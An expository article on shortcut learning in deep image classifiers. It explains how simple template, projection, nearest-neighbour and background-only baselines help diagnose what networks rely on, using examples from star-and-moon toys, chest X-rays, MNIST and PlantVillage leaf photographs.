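# Simple interpretable baselines for diagnosing what deep image classifiers rely on

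## What a shortcut is and what a simple classifier can show about it

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which pass the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic that depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the network on a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and gradually adjusting them until the network's labels mostly match the given ones. The builders then measure accuracy on a test set, which consists of labelled pictures that were not used in training.

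A good test score shows that a network has found some rule that carries over to new pictures, but it doesn't show what the rule is. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can label many cow pictures correctly by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites work in which classifiers failed on cows at the beach. Nobody can read the rule off millions of weights, but a researcher can build a second classifier, simple enough that its rule is clear, and compare the two.

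### Why an ordinary test set misses shortcuts

Builders usually get their test set by randomly splitting one pool of pictures into training and test sets, which are then called "same-source" or, in statistics, independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The split guards against memorisation, because a network that had only stored the training pictures would fail on the test pictures, but it preserves coincidences in the pool. If nine in ten cows in the pool stand on grass, about nine in ten will do so in both sets, and a grass detector will score about as well in the test as it did in training. Only test data collected or constructed in another way, called "different-source" or out-of-distribution (o.o.d.), can break the link between cows and grass.

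A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but fails when the data are collected differently. This is a working definition; *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal one. Part of the difficulty is that whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on what people want the classifier to detect. For example, grass is the wrong cue for "cow" only because people wanted a cow detector.

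Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example to show how shortcuts arise. They made 4,000 training pictures, each showing a white star or a white moon on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels, with half of each kind. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can tell the stars from the moons in these pictures: one uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Any number of further pictures made the same way would fit all three rules equally well.

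They then trained a small fully connected network on the pictures, with three layers of 1,024 units, each receiving input from the whole layer before it. It reached 100% accuracy in training but scored 51.0% on 2,000 new pictures in which the star or moon could lie anywhere on the canvas. This score suggests that the network classified shapes by their position, though Geirhos and colleagues describe it as a fall to random guessing. In roughly half of the new pictures, the shape lay in a quarter of the canvas where its kind had appeared in training, and the network should have classified those correctly. If it had guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 75%. A total near 50% means that it was wrong on nearly all of the rest, calling a star a moon because of where the star was.

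The same ambiguity affects networks of practical size. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different networks with equivalent scores on same-source data. The score doesn't determine which of these networks the procedure returns, and they may behave quite differently in use.

Chest X-rays provide a real example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on pooled X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on unseen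 X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

A drop like this shows that the sources differed, but not how. Zech and colleagues suspected that the network was exploiting the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. In the training data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried the pneumonia label against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a network could predict the disease fairly well by recognising the hospital. To test this, they assembled new training pools that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on same-source X-rays and 0.732 on those from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the same-source score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The individual figures are rough because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia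 cases, but the gap between same-source and Indiana scores was significant for all four unbalanced pools and not for the balanced one.

Training on data from a single region does not guarantee that a network will avoid shortcuts either. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports networks that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers found a similar gap when they trained on a dataset from one region, which they had expected to be cleaner.

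### Reference classifiers

A reference classifier is a classifier simple enough for researchers to inspect and compare with a deep network. It is transparent because a person can write down its whole rule and trace each of its mistakes to the pixels that caused it.

The star-and-moon pictures allow a very short one. Count the white pixels in each quarter of the canvas and compute

D = (top right + bottom left) − (top left + bottom right).

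The rule is to answer "star" if D is positive and "moon" otherwise. It gets every training picture right, provided that each shape stays inside its quarter, and about half of the pictures right once position is random. When it is wrong, the complete explanation is that the white pixels lay in the wrong quarters. No such explanation is available for the errors of the network that Zech and colleagues used, which has 6,963,081 parameters. They describe the available methods for finding which features drove its predictions as inexact.

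The study by Zech and colleagues includes a classifier even shorter than the quarter rule. It ignores the image and ranks each X-ray by the average pneumonia rate of the hospital it came from. On the pooled test set, this rule reached an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931, which is far above the 0.5 expected by chance but only 0.070 above the hospital rule. When they tested the same network within each hospital, where the hospital's identity is no help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

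Most of the reference classifiers in this field use the picture, either by comparing it with the average image of each class, reducing it to a few coordinates, or looking up the most similar training image. Researchers also train classifiers on a reduced input, such as the background with the object blacked out. Such a classifier may be a deep network, with a rule as opaque as any other network's, but researchers still know what information it had to work with.

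Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing such baselines, such as a model that answers questions about a film without receiving the film as input. They also adapt a maxim from animal psychology, that one should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. This seems right as a rule about who bears the burden of proof, but the network may not have used that shortcut.

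### Sufficiency, agreement and reliance

Comparing a deep network with a simple classifier can address three different questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer another.

**Sufficiency** means that the cue alone is enough to predict the labels. To test this, a researcher trains a classifier on only the cue and measures how far its accuracy exceeds chance. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*. They took photographs in nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large public collection, removed the objects and trained networks on what was left. These networks labelled about 40 to 50% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

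**Agreement** is the extent to which the deep network and the simple classifier make mistakes on the same images. For the star-and-moon pictures, one would run the quarter rule and the fully connected network on the pictures with random positions and compare their mistakes. If the network relies on position, the two should make nearly the same mistakes. Same-source pictures can't be used for this comparison because neither classifier makes mistakes on them. The usual measure of overlap, error consistency (κ), corrects for the overlap expected by chance given the two accuracies.

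**Reliance** means that the network's answer changes when someone changes the cue and holds everything else fixed. Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. Both sets contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the background's class. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on pictures from the nine classes.

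Newer networks still rely on backgrounds, but only partly. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models of several designs on objects pasted onto backgrounds that were progressively less related to them. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related. With the object on a plain or noise background, accuracy was only about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs, so these models got most of their answers from the object.

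It is tempting to pass from sufficiency to reliance: the labels follow from the background, the network predicts the labels, so the network must be using the background. The toy example already refutes this. Geirhos and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same 4,000 pictures, and it scored 100% both in training and on the pictures with random positions. Position was exactly as sufficient for this network as for the fully connected one. But a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the canvas, and this one then averaged the results, which discards most of the information about where anything was. (Whether it went by shape or by the number of white pixels is still open, since the test did not vary size.)

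The best direct test of the inference comes from language research, where classifiers that receive only part of the input have a longer history. The task is to decide whether a premise implies a second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model without access to the premise was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for a model given both sentences. They then took 300 examples that a simple model had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed while the second sentence stayed the same. A model that ignored premises would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new correct answer in 76 to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. For the sixth, from "neither" to "implies", it was correct in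 only 42% of cases, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. Still, the model mostly used the premise, and Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input result is a warning sign but does not prove reliance.

A network does not always prefer the cue that better predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the class. When the circle was larger, a standard network relied on it too heavily, even where its colour was the less reliable predictor. Because the two cues were correlated, even the best possible rule would make some use of both. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on a cue minus that of the optimal classifier, which is linear for their data. In related experiments with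 abstract data, linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. A linear reference classifier may therefore be a poor stand-in for a deep network, since it may weigh the same cues differently even when trained on the same data.

A simple classifier and a deep network can share many mistakes without sharing a cue, because some pictures are hard for every model. This limits what their agreement can show, even though agreement looks like stronger evidence because it concerns the network's behaviour on each picture. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven image models chosen to be as different as possible. Essentially all of them were right on 46.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures, and essentially all were wrong on 11.5%. When Meding and colleagues removed those pictures, the overlap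 in errors between different models often fell close to zero. Models can also share mistakes when they use different cues that tend to occur together. For example, a rule based on background colour and a network that responds to background texture will both miss a cow on the beach.

If a classifier restricted to one part of the input does badly, that part may be free of shortcuts, but the dataset as a whole may still contain them. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this with the same kind of sentence pairs. Adding one word of the premise to the second sentence let a model solve 15% of the "hard" examples on which models without the premise had failed.

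Direct intervention on the cue is therefore the proper evidence for reliance, but the result can depend on how the experimenter intervenes. Geirhos and colleagues repeat the widely held view that deep networks rely on texture and largely ignore shape. They cite tests with conflict images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, where the network must classify by one cue or the other. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour instead of putting them in conflict, and concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape.

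## How template, projection and nearest-neighbour classifiers decide

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A 28 by 28 pixel picture is a list x of 784 numbers, which is also a point in 784-dimensional space. Template, projection and nearest-neighbour classifiers all use two operations on such lists. The dot product w·x is the sum of the pixels in x, each weighted by the matching entry of w. The squared distance |x − y|² adds up the squared differences between matching pixels, and is 0 for identical pictures.

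Neither operation takes account of where a pixel lies. Shuffling the pixels of every training and test picture in the same way would not change these classifiers' answers. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a mid-1990s comparison of digit recognisers, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues make this point about a related method that also compares whole pictures. Convolutional networks are different because their small filters combine neighbouring pixels, which the shuffle separates.

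### Template classifiers

A template classifier averages the training pictures of each class, pixel by pixel, and assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer average. Call the two averages μA and μB. The rule is to answer A if |x − μA|² is smaller than |x − μB|², which expands to

|x|² − 2μA·x + |μA|² < |x|² − 2μB·x + |μB|².

The term |x|² cancels, and rearranging the rest gives

(μA − μB)·x > (|μA|² − |μB|²)/2.

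So the rule compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a fixed threshold, which makes it a linear classifier. (With more than two classes, it picks the class with the largest value of μ·x − |μ|²/2.) The weights, μA − μB, form a picture that a researcher can view. A pixel that is brighter on average in A counts towards A, while one with the same average in both classes has weight zero, however much it varies from picture to picture.

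Changing pixels of weight zero does not affect the rule's answer. Neither do changes that cancel out in the sum, as random noise spread over many pixels mostly does. Moving an object can change the answer, because the object then falls on weights meant for other parts of the picture. Brighter lighting can also change it, because it raises the sum but not the threshold. If a class has two quite different appearances, such as dogs facing left and dogs facing right, its average is a blur that resembles neither.

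Averaging the pictures in a class tends to preserve whatever appears in the same place in most of them. Photographed objects rarely do, but a printed mark in the corner of an X-ray or a strip of grass along the bottom of a photograph does. A template classifier is therefore fairly sensitive to shortcuts that stay in one place, but it detects shortcuts that move around poorly.

A linear classifier can also learn its weights through training instead of taking them from averages. Logistic regression, the most common method of this kind, adjusts the weights to fit the labels. It still computes a weighted sum plus a constant for each class, but it can give weight to a pixel whose average is the same in both classes if that pixel helps cancel unwanted variation in other pixels.

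### Projection classifiers

A projection classifier computes a few weighted sums, w₁·x, w₂·x and so on, and discards everything else about the picture. Two pictures with the same sums get the same label, even if they look nothing alike. The directions w therefore determine which changes to a picture can affect its label.

One choice is the direction that best separates the classes relative to their spread. The template classifier uses μA − μB, which ignores how much the pictures vary within each class. Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for this by using

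w = Σ⁻¹(μA − μB),

where Σ, the within-class covariance matrix, records how much each pixel varies within a class and how the pixels vary together. If the pixels vary independently, the formula just divides each pixel's difference in averages by its variance. A pixel with a difference of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 gets a weight of 2, and one with a difference of only 0.1 but a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 10. A faint but steady cue can thus outweigh a strong but erratic one. This is good statistics when the test pictures come from the same source. It also means that the discriminant will seize on a faint shortcut, such as a slight difference in exposure between two cameras, and will fail when the cameras change.

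Another choice is the principal components. The first is the direction along which the pictures vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A researcher can compute them for all the pictures together and then classify the coordinates by some other rule. The computation doesn't use the labels, so if most of the variation comes from lighting, the first few coordinates will mostly describe lighting and may not capture a small difference between the classes.

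Computing the components separately for each class gives a classifier directly. Let v₁, …, vₘ be the first m components of class c, each of length 1. The residual

r(x) = |x − μc|² − [v₁·(x − μc)]² − … − [vₘ·(x − μc)]²

is the part of the difference between x and the class average that the components can't account for. The rule picks the class with the smallest residual. With m = 0 this is the template classifier. Each added component forgives one kind of variation that was common in the class, such as a change of lighting, but a variation that was rare in training still counts against the picture. Too many components forgive too much, and pictures of other classes begin to fit as well.

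### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the whole training set. For a new picture x, it computes the squared distance |x − xᵢ|² to every stored picture xᵢ, finds the k closest, and gives x their most common label. With k = 1, x gets the label of the closest picture. The formula is short but the classifier stores a lot of data, so researchers can inspect it by looking at the neighbours behind each mistake.

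Because a nearest-neighbour classifier never averages training pictures, it can handle classes with many appearances. For example, it can recognise dogs facing left and dogs facing right if the training set has plenty of both. In general, it tolerates a change if some training picture of the right class already shows something close to it. A larger k reduces the effect of an occasional wrong label, but a rare appearance with only one or two examples is then outvoted.

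Classifiers that compare images by pixel distance typically err when the images are misaligned. LeCun and colleagues note that misalignment can put a large distance between otherwise identical pictures. For example, if a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel sideways on a black canvas, 20 pixels go dark and 20 others light up, so the squared distance from the original is 40. The squared distance from the original to a blank canvas is only 20, so by this measure the blank canvas resembles the line more than the shifted copy does. The distance also counts every pixel equally, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

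### An example with five pixels

The rules are easiest to compare on pictures small enough to work out by hand. Suppose four pixels form a ring, each bright (1) or dark (0). In class A, two adjacent pixels are bright (1100, 0110, 0011 or 1001). In class B, two opposite pixels are bright (1010 or 0101). A fifth pixel, the background, is 1 in every class A training picture and 0 in every class B training picture. The arrangement of the ring is the intended feature, and the background is a perfect shortcut. A conflict image has the ring of one class and the background of the other.

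Each ring pixel is bright in half of the A patterns and in half of the B patterns. If the patterns within a class are equally common, the averages are

μA = (½, ½, ½, ½, 1) and μB = (½, ½, ½, ½, 0).

Their difference is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the threshold is (2 − 1)/2 = ½. The template classifier therefore predicts A whenever the background is brighter than ½, regardless of the ring. It classifies all the training images correctly but misclassifies all the conflict images.

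No weighted sum of the ring pixels can put all of A above a threshold and all of B below it, because any such sum has the same average over the A patterns as over the B patterns. Fisher's discriminant also relies on the background. (Strictly, Σ has no inverse here, because the background never varies within a class, but adding a little noise to every pixel fixes that.) Fitting principal components to each class separately does slightly better. Two components describe all the variation among the A patterns, and one describes the variation among the B patterns. On a conflict image, the right class leaves a residual of 1 from the background and the wrong class leaves a residual of 1 from the ring, so the classes tie.

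One-nearest-neighbour classifies the conflict images correctly if every pattern is in the training set. The ring 1100 on background 0 differs from the training image with the same ring only in the background, a squared distance of 1. The nearest B image has the same background but differs in two ring pixels, a squared distance of 2. The same holds for every other conflict image. But the result depends on the brightness of A's background. If it is 2 instead of 1, the squared distance to the training image with the same ring rises to 4, while the squared distance to the nearest image of the wrong class stays at 2, so the classifier gets every conflict image wrong. It starts to fail when the background value exceeds √2, about 1.41.

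A rule that counts adjacent bright pairs classifies all of these cases correctly. If the ring pixels are p₁ to p₄, the rule computes p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₄ + p₄p₁, which is 1 for every A pattern and 0 for every B pattern. This sum does not use the background.

| Rule | Training pictures | Conflict images, background of A = 1 | Conflict images, background of A = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | all right | all wrong | all wrong |
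| Fisher's discriminant | all right | all wrong | all wrong |
| Principal components of each class | all right | tie | all wrong |
| One nearest neighbour | all right | all right | all wrong |
| Adjacent bright pairs | all right | all right | all right |

Only the conflict images distinguish the rules. One-nearest-neighbour classifies them correctly, but this depends on having stored the exact ring. If we remove 1100 from the training set and use it as a test picture, its ring differs in two pixels from both the nearest A ring and the nearest B ring. The background then decides the answer, which is A on background 1 and B on background 0. Voting can have a similar effect. For example, the training set might hold each A pattern once and each B pattern twice, to make the classes equal in size. With k = 3, the nearest neighbour of an A ring on background 0 is the stored picture with the same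 ring, but the next four are all B pictures, so B wins by two votes to one.

With the brighter background, the template classifier and one-nearest-neighbour give the same answer on all twelve possible pictures, including the conflict images, but they use different information. If the background is 1, halfway between its two training values, one-nearest-neighbour gets every ring right (a squared distance of 1 against 3), while the template classifier produces a tie. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every conflict image in a test and still disagree when the shortcut is weaker.

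### Early results on digits and toys

Researchers first compared these rules with convolutional networks on handwritten digits. MNIST, which became the standard collection, was created after classifiers did poorly on digits from a different source. The American standards institute NIST had held a competition in which the training digits came from census workers and the test digits from high-school students. Many competitors got below 1% error on held-out digits from the census workers but did much worse on the students' digits. LeCun and colleagues then mixed the two sources to make new training and test sets with the same distribution. This made it easier to compare methods, but it removed the difference between training and test data that had exposed the weakness.

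MNIST has 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits, centred and scaled to a common size. The error rates below come from LeCun and Cortes's web page *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, which collected results up to 2010. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

| Classifier | Error on the digits as supplied | Error after straightening slanted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with trained weights | 12.0% | 8.4% |
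| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 40 principal components, then a quadratic rule | 3.3% | not listed |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet-5) | 0.95% | not listed |

Straightening the digits halved the error of the nearest-neighbour rule. Removing noise, blurring the images, allowing shifts of up to two pixels and using a slightly different distance lowered the error further, to 1.22%. Another version of the rule uses tangent distance. As a digit gradually rotates, shifts or thickens, it traces a curve in pixel space. Tangent distance approximates all such small distortions by a flat surface through each picture and measures the distance between surfaces instead of between points. Its error was 1.1%, the same as that of the convolutional network LeNet-4. Nearest-neighbour rules with more flexible deformations later reached 0.52%,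 but by 2010 the best network on the page had an error of 0.35%.

So most of the gap between nearest neighbours and the early convolutional networks came from misalignment, which a better distance measure could correct. Small differences between the page's entries deserve less weight, because two groups reported error rates of 5.0% and 3.09% for what it lists as the same nearest-neighbour rule on unprocessed digits.

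Pure templates do much worse. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, matched MNIST test digits to the average image μ of each class and got 63.1% right. That figure probably understates the template classifier's accuracy, because they chose the class with the largest dot product μ·x without subtracting |μ|²/2, and this omission favours digits with a lot of ink. A similar omission lowered the accuracy of their trained logistic regression from 92.46% to 83.8% when they matched digits by its weights alone.

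Turning an object around changes its image far more than a shift or slant does. In *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004) photographed 50 toys from five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals, and tried to leave shape as the only useful cue. They painted every toy the same green, used greyscale pictures, and rescaled the toys because the aeroplanes would otherwise have been larger than the human figures. They photographed each toy from 9 heights and 18 directions under 6 kinds of lighting. They trained the classifiers on half of the toys in each category and tested them on the other half.

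A linear classifier had an error of 30.2%, one-nearest-neighbour 18.4%, and a convolutional network 6.6%, compared with 80% for guessing. Reducing the pictures to 95 principal components before looking for neighbours lowered the error slightly, to 16.6%, so the discarded components held little information that the nearest-neighbour classifier could use. The researchers were most surprised that nearest neighbours worked at all on raw pixels. One likely reason is that the training set had 4,860 pictures per category, so a new toy often had a neighbour in a similar pose and light. The dataset's makers had tried to remove shortcuts, yet this simple classifier still got more than 80% right, so a strong baseline is not always evidence of a shortcut.

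### Aligning images before comparing them

Tangent distance forgives small distortions. Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *A statistical analysis of an image classification problem*, went further and removed position, size and brightness altogether before comparing pictures. They assume that each class has one ideal picture f, which is zero outside the object, and that every image of d by d pixels is a deformed copy of it. The pixel in column j and row ℓ has the value

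X(j, ℓ) = η · f(ξj/d − τ, ξ′ℓ/d − τ′),

where τ and τ′ move the object, ξ and ξ′ stretch or shrink it along each axis, and η changes its brightness. All five numbers are random and unknown.

The image-alignment classifier finds the smallest upright rectangle that contains every non-zero pixel and stretches its contents to fill a standard square. It then divides each pixel value by the square root of the sum of all the squared values, which removes differences in overall brightness. A new image gets the label of the closest training image after both are processed this way, so the method is one-nearest-neighbour with a different notion of distance.

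Whether the classifier can succeed depends on D, which Langer and Schmidt-Hieber define as the relative difference that remains between the two classes' ideal pictures after either one is shifted, stretched and brightened to match the other as closely as possible. They prove that the classifier makes no mistakes if D is larger than a constant times 1/d, even with only one training image per class. The constant depends on how abruptly the brightness changes, how irregular the object's outline is and how much the object may shrink. The threshold scales with 1/d, the width of a pixel, because the rectangle can only be located to within a few pixels. They also construct pairs of ideal pictures that differ by about 1/(8d) but produce identical pixel values, so no classifier could improve on this threshold by more than a constant factor.

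More pixels make the problem easier in this setting, although statistical theory usually treats each extra pixel as making a problem harder. The corresponding guarantee for a convolutional network is weaker because it requires a separation of order 1/√d and a number of training images that grows faster than d⁴, where d⁴ is about 615,000 for d = 28. These conditions are sufficient, and a network may well do better in practice. Langer and Schmidt-Hieber sketch a more elaborate network that would need a separation of only order 1/d.

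In a test on randomly deformed MNIST digits, where all the images were copies of one original 0 and one original 4, the alignment classifier was nearly perfect after two training images. For 1 against 7, its error was 12% with two images and close to zero with more than 16. Three convolutional networks still made many mistakes with 64 images, the largest training set they were given. The comparison favours the alignment classifier because the data was generated with the same deformations that the method undoes. When each digit had ten different originals, the alignment classifier also did badly until it had seen a copy of each one, after which it was perfect.

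As with a reduced input, the researcher knows which cues this classifier cannot use. In the star-and-moon pictures, alignment removes differences in the shape's size and in which quarter of the canvas it occupies, so any success must come from the shape itself. Alignment also removes some legitimate information, because it stretches the two axes separately and so turns a square and a long rectangle into the same picture. It also needs an empty background, since one stray bright pixel in a corner enlarges the bounding rectangle and spoils the alignment. Langer and Schmidt-Hieber suggest ignoring pixels below a brightness threshold, but that would not help with a meadow behind a cow.

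### Recovering a template from a network

A researcher can also run the comparison in the other direction and extract a template from the deep network. The method comes from experiments on human vision, where psychologists call the result a classification image. They show an observer many pictures of random noise and ask for a choice between two classes each time. The estimated template is

c = (average of the noise answered "A") − (average of the noise answered "B").

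To see why this works, suppose the observer is a linear classifier that answers A when w·z exceeds a threshold, and z is white noise, with an independent, normally distributed value for each pixel. Each noise picture is the sum of a part along w and a part perpendicular to w. Only the part along w affects the answer. The perpendicular part is independent of the answer, so it averages out to zero in both piles over many trials, and c becomes a positive multiple of w. Experimenters often add the noise to a faint picture of A or B, then average the noise separately for each picture shown so that the picture itself does not affect the template.

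*Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014) describes the goal as a decision function that makes the same mistakes as the observer. A method that achieved this would be ideal for finding out what a network relies on, but the argument above assumes a linear observer. *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* warns that the template may be distorted for other observers.

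In the five-pixel example, suppose the rule that counts adjacent bright pairs outputs A if there is at least one, and is tested on random patterns of zeros and ones. Nine of the sixteen possible ring patterns contain an adjacent pair, and each ring pixel is bright in six of those nine and in two of the other seven. The recovered template therefore has a weight of 6/9 − 2/7, about 0.38, on every ring pixel and 0 on the background. The template correctly shows that the rule does not use the background, but it makes the rule look like a detector of bright rings. Since every A and B picture has exactly two bright ring pixels, the template gives them all the same score.

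Borji and Lin applied the method to a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. They gave it a million noise images and averaged the ones it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits. But when they used the averages as templates to classify real test digits, accuracy was only 25.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. Since the network was almost always right, the templates matched its answer for only about a quarter of the digits.

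The network's nonlinearity does not explain all of that loss. The same procedure on logistic regression, which is linear, gave templates with 47.6% accuracy, while the model's actual weights gave 83.8%. One reason may be that, with ten classes, the noise assigned to a digit depends on the weights of the other nine as well as its own. The logistic-regression templates looked nothing like digits but classified them better than the network's recognisable templates did, so a template that looks convincing to a person is not necessarily faithful to the model. The method is more dependable for finding a fixed spot that matters, and it located small marks that Borji and Lin had added to some training images.

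Borji and Lin mixed noise with real digits and found that the templates of two-digit networks grew fainter as the share of noise increased, although the template from pure noise still resembled the one from mixtures with less noise. More trials help, because the noise left in an average of m pictures shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* reports that people need thousands of trials with pure noise, but only several hundred when the noise lies over a blurred base image. Networks can run more trials than people, and about 10,000 noise images were enough for the digit templates to begin to appear.

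More trials don't help if the network hardly ever gives a particular answer. In tests using a collection of clothing pictures, Borji and Lin fed a network a million images of structured noise. It assigned 484,047 of them to one class and only 3 to another, and the average of those 3 is still noise. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reports that AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks trained on ImageNet, answered "bottle" for practically every picture once the added noise was strong enough. The average noise in the "bottle" images is then the average of all the noise, a flat grey, and there are practically no other images to average and subtract.

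The problem of alignment also returns with photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the templates that Borji and Lin recovered did not resemble the objects. These templates classified 23.71% of the test pictures correctly, not far below the 28.69% for the average training images, which are also blurs. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best network in their test, ResNet152, assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. Its templates were right 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. GoogLeNet put all million noise images into one class.

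## Classifiers shown only backgrounds, colours or image resolution

Templates, projections and nearest-neighbour classifiers apply a simple rule to the whole picture. Researchers can instead give a classifier less information, for example only the background or the average colour, and compare its accuracy with that of guessing.

### Eight pixels from a leaf photograph

PlantVillage is a widely used public collection of plant disease photographs. It holds 54,305 pictures of single leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "tomato late blight" and "healthy tomato". The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background, and photographed it outdoors with one digital camera, on sunny or cloudy days. Deep networks trained on PlantVillage usually label more than 98% of its test pictures correctly.

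Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, trained a random forest on only eight of the 65,536 pixels in each picture: the four corners and the middle of each side. These pixels show only the background. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the pixel values and then votes for a class. With a standard software library's default settings, the forest labelled 49.0% of the test pictures correctly. Guessing among 38 equally common classes would give 2.6%.

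As a control, Noyan applied the same procedure to the MNIST digits, where guessing gives 10%. The forest scored 11.7%, about what it would get by always answering "1", the most common digit. So the procedure doesn't produce high scores when the backgrounds carry no information about the class. But this was an easy control, because MNIST digits sit on a uniform black background unaffected by camera or weather. Leaf photographs taken in random order would have been a harder control.

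Noyan distinguishes two possible reasons why a plain background predicts a disease. Background bias is a link between an object and its usual surroundings, such as fish and water. Capture bias is a difference between classes caused by how the pictures were taken, including the camera, the lighting and the photographer's habits. Blight has no natural connection with a grey background, so Noyan attributes the result mainly to capture bias. This is an argument by elimination, but it is plausible. If the photographers worked through one disease at a time, the pictures in each class would share the lighting of a few sessions. A random split would then put pictures from the same session into both the training and test sets, and the forest could classify the test pictures by recognising the session.

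Removing the background does not solve this problem, because the lighting also affects the brightness of the leaf. A pixel's brightness is roughly the strength of the light multiplied by the share of it that the surface reflects. If the light has strength 200 in one session and 120 in another, a leaf that reflects a fifth of it has brightness 40 in the first and 24 in the second, so a classifier could still use the leaf to tell the sessions apart. Noyan discusses an earlier result in which Mohanty and colleagues removed the backgrounds from PlantVillage and lost less than 1% of their network's performance. The network may have relied on symptoms, or on differences in lighting that remained visible on the leaf.

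Noyan tried to measure capture bias within the leaf by reducing each picture to one number, its blur. A random forest given only this number had an accuracy of 11.7% when blur was measured on the whole picture, 10.8% on the background and 10.0% on the leaf alone. Noyan concludes that removing the background leaves a similar amount of bias.

The blur test is much weaker evidence than the eight-pixel test. The 2.6% baseline assumes classes of equal size, but one tomato disease has at least 3,209 pictures, or 5.9% of the collection, so always guessing that disease would score more than twice as well. The right baseline is the same forest trained on shuffled labels, which Noyan does not report. The test also measures blur on the leaf itself, so some of the 10.0% accuracy could come from the symptoms. Measures of blur generally depend on how much fine detail a picture contains, and a spotted leaf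 may have more of it than a healthy one. Neither problem affects the eight-pixel result, which is far too high for unequal class sizes to explain and uses no part of the leaf.

Adding pictures from other sources to a dataset can introduce new shortcuts. Noyan describes an extension of PlantVillage to 58 classes, of which 18 had only field photographs, 28 had only laboratory photographs and 12 had both. A network trained on this collection can rule out many classes by distinguishing field photographs from laboratory ones. Noyan recommends listing nuisance factors such as the setting before taking pictures, then holding them constant or varying them at random across the classes.

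### A network tested with the background removed

The eight-pixel result shows that the background is enough to predict many of the labels, but not whether a deep network uses it. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, tested a network on three versions of 3,109 PlantVillage pictures. The pictures came from the collection's tomato, potato and pepper subset, which has 20,638 pictures in 15 classes.

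| Version of the test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% |
| Leaf only, on black | 96.62% |
| Background only, with the leaf masked out | 23.58% |

Removing the background lowered the network's accuracy by 2.35 percentage points. A network that relied heavily on the background would have lost far more, so this one relied mostly on the leaf. The background alone still helped a little. Always naming the largest class would give about 15.5% accuracy, which is a better baseline here than the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 equal classes.

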